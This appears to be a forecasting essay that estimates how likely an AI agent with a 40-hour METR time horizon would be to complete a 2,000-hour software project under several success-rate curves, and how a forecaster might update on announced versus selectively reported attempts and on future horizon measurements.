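Suppose the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks, and a developer then announces that its agent has finished a software project that would take a person 2,000 hours, or a working year. How surprising this is depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

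With a constant failure rate, the chance of success is 2^(−2000/40), or 2^(−50), which is about 10⁻¹⁵. On a logistic curve like METR's, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the log odds fall by 0.6 × log₂(50), or 3.4, so the chance is about 3%. Hamilton's curve, whose failure rate falls as the task goes on, gives 0.07%.

The project may also suit agents unusually well. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on easily checked software tasks is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, which would make it 800 hours. The table gives the chance of success on one attempt under each assumption.

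| Success curve | 40-hour horizon | 800-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 10⁻¹⁵ | 18% |
| Falling failure rate (K = 0.6) | 0.07% | 30% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 per doubling | 3% | 31% |

The success rules out a constant failure rate combined with a 40-hour horizon on this project. Undisclosed failed attempts can't explain it, because even a billion attempts would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a success. A constant failure rate remains possible if the horizon on this kind of project is 800 hours. The run tests the constant failure rate and the 40-hour horizon together, so it can't show which was wrong.

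Suppose the forecaster trusts the logistic curve and had given the 800-hour horizon a 25% chance for this kind of project. The number of attempts determines how much the success should raise that probability. The table assumes the attempts are independent.

| What the developer did | Chance that the horizon is 800 hours | Expected success rate on 80-hour projects of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 49% |
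| Announced one attempt in advance, and it succeeded | 76% | 75% |
| Made 50 attempts and reported only that it had a success | 29% | 51% |
| Made 50 attempts and reported that exactly one succeeded | Almost zero | 35% |

A success in a single announced attempt is strong evidence of a longer horizon, because it is 9.5 times as likely for an agent with an 800-hour horizon as for one with a 40-hour horizon. With 50 hidden attempts, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at least once 81% of the time, so announcing a success adds very little evidence. Learning that only one of the 50 attempts succeeded would even lower the forecast, because an agent with an 800-hour horizon should have succeeded about 15 times. In practice, 50 runs on a single project provide less evidence than 50 runs on different projects, because runs on the same project aren't independent.

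The forecaster should also check whether the task would really take 2,000 hours. If it would take 500, the chance of success with a 40-hour horizon rises from 3% to 10%. The project might also divide cleanly into smaller tasks, such as 250 eight-hour tasks, each with reliable tests. On the logistic curve, the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each one. It would almost never complete all 250 on the first try, but with ten independent tries at each, it would finish the whole project more than 99.99% of the time. Success would then show that agents can do eight-hour tasks and that someone had found a good way to divide the work.

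None of this changes the doubling time. The forecaster may raise the level for easily checked projects, where agents may already be able to complete 80-hour tasks, but should not change the forecast for judgment-heavy work.

The slope needs a different test, which the forecaster can specify now. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the best model's horizon should reach about 127 hours by March 2027 if horizons double every 3.6 months, and 72 hours if they double every seven. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, a result of exactly 127 hours would favor the faster trend by a little under 4 to 1, which should change the weights on the two trends but not settle which is right. By September 2027 the trends would be 1.6 doublings apart, and a result exactly on the faster one would favor it by about 190 to 1.
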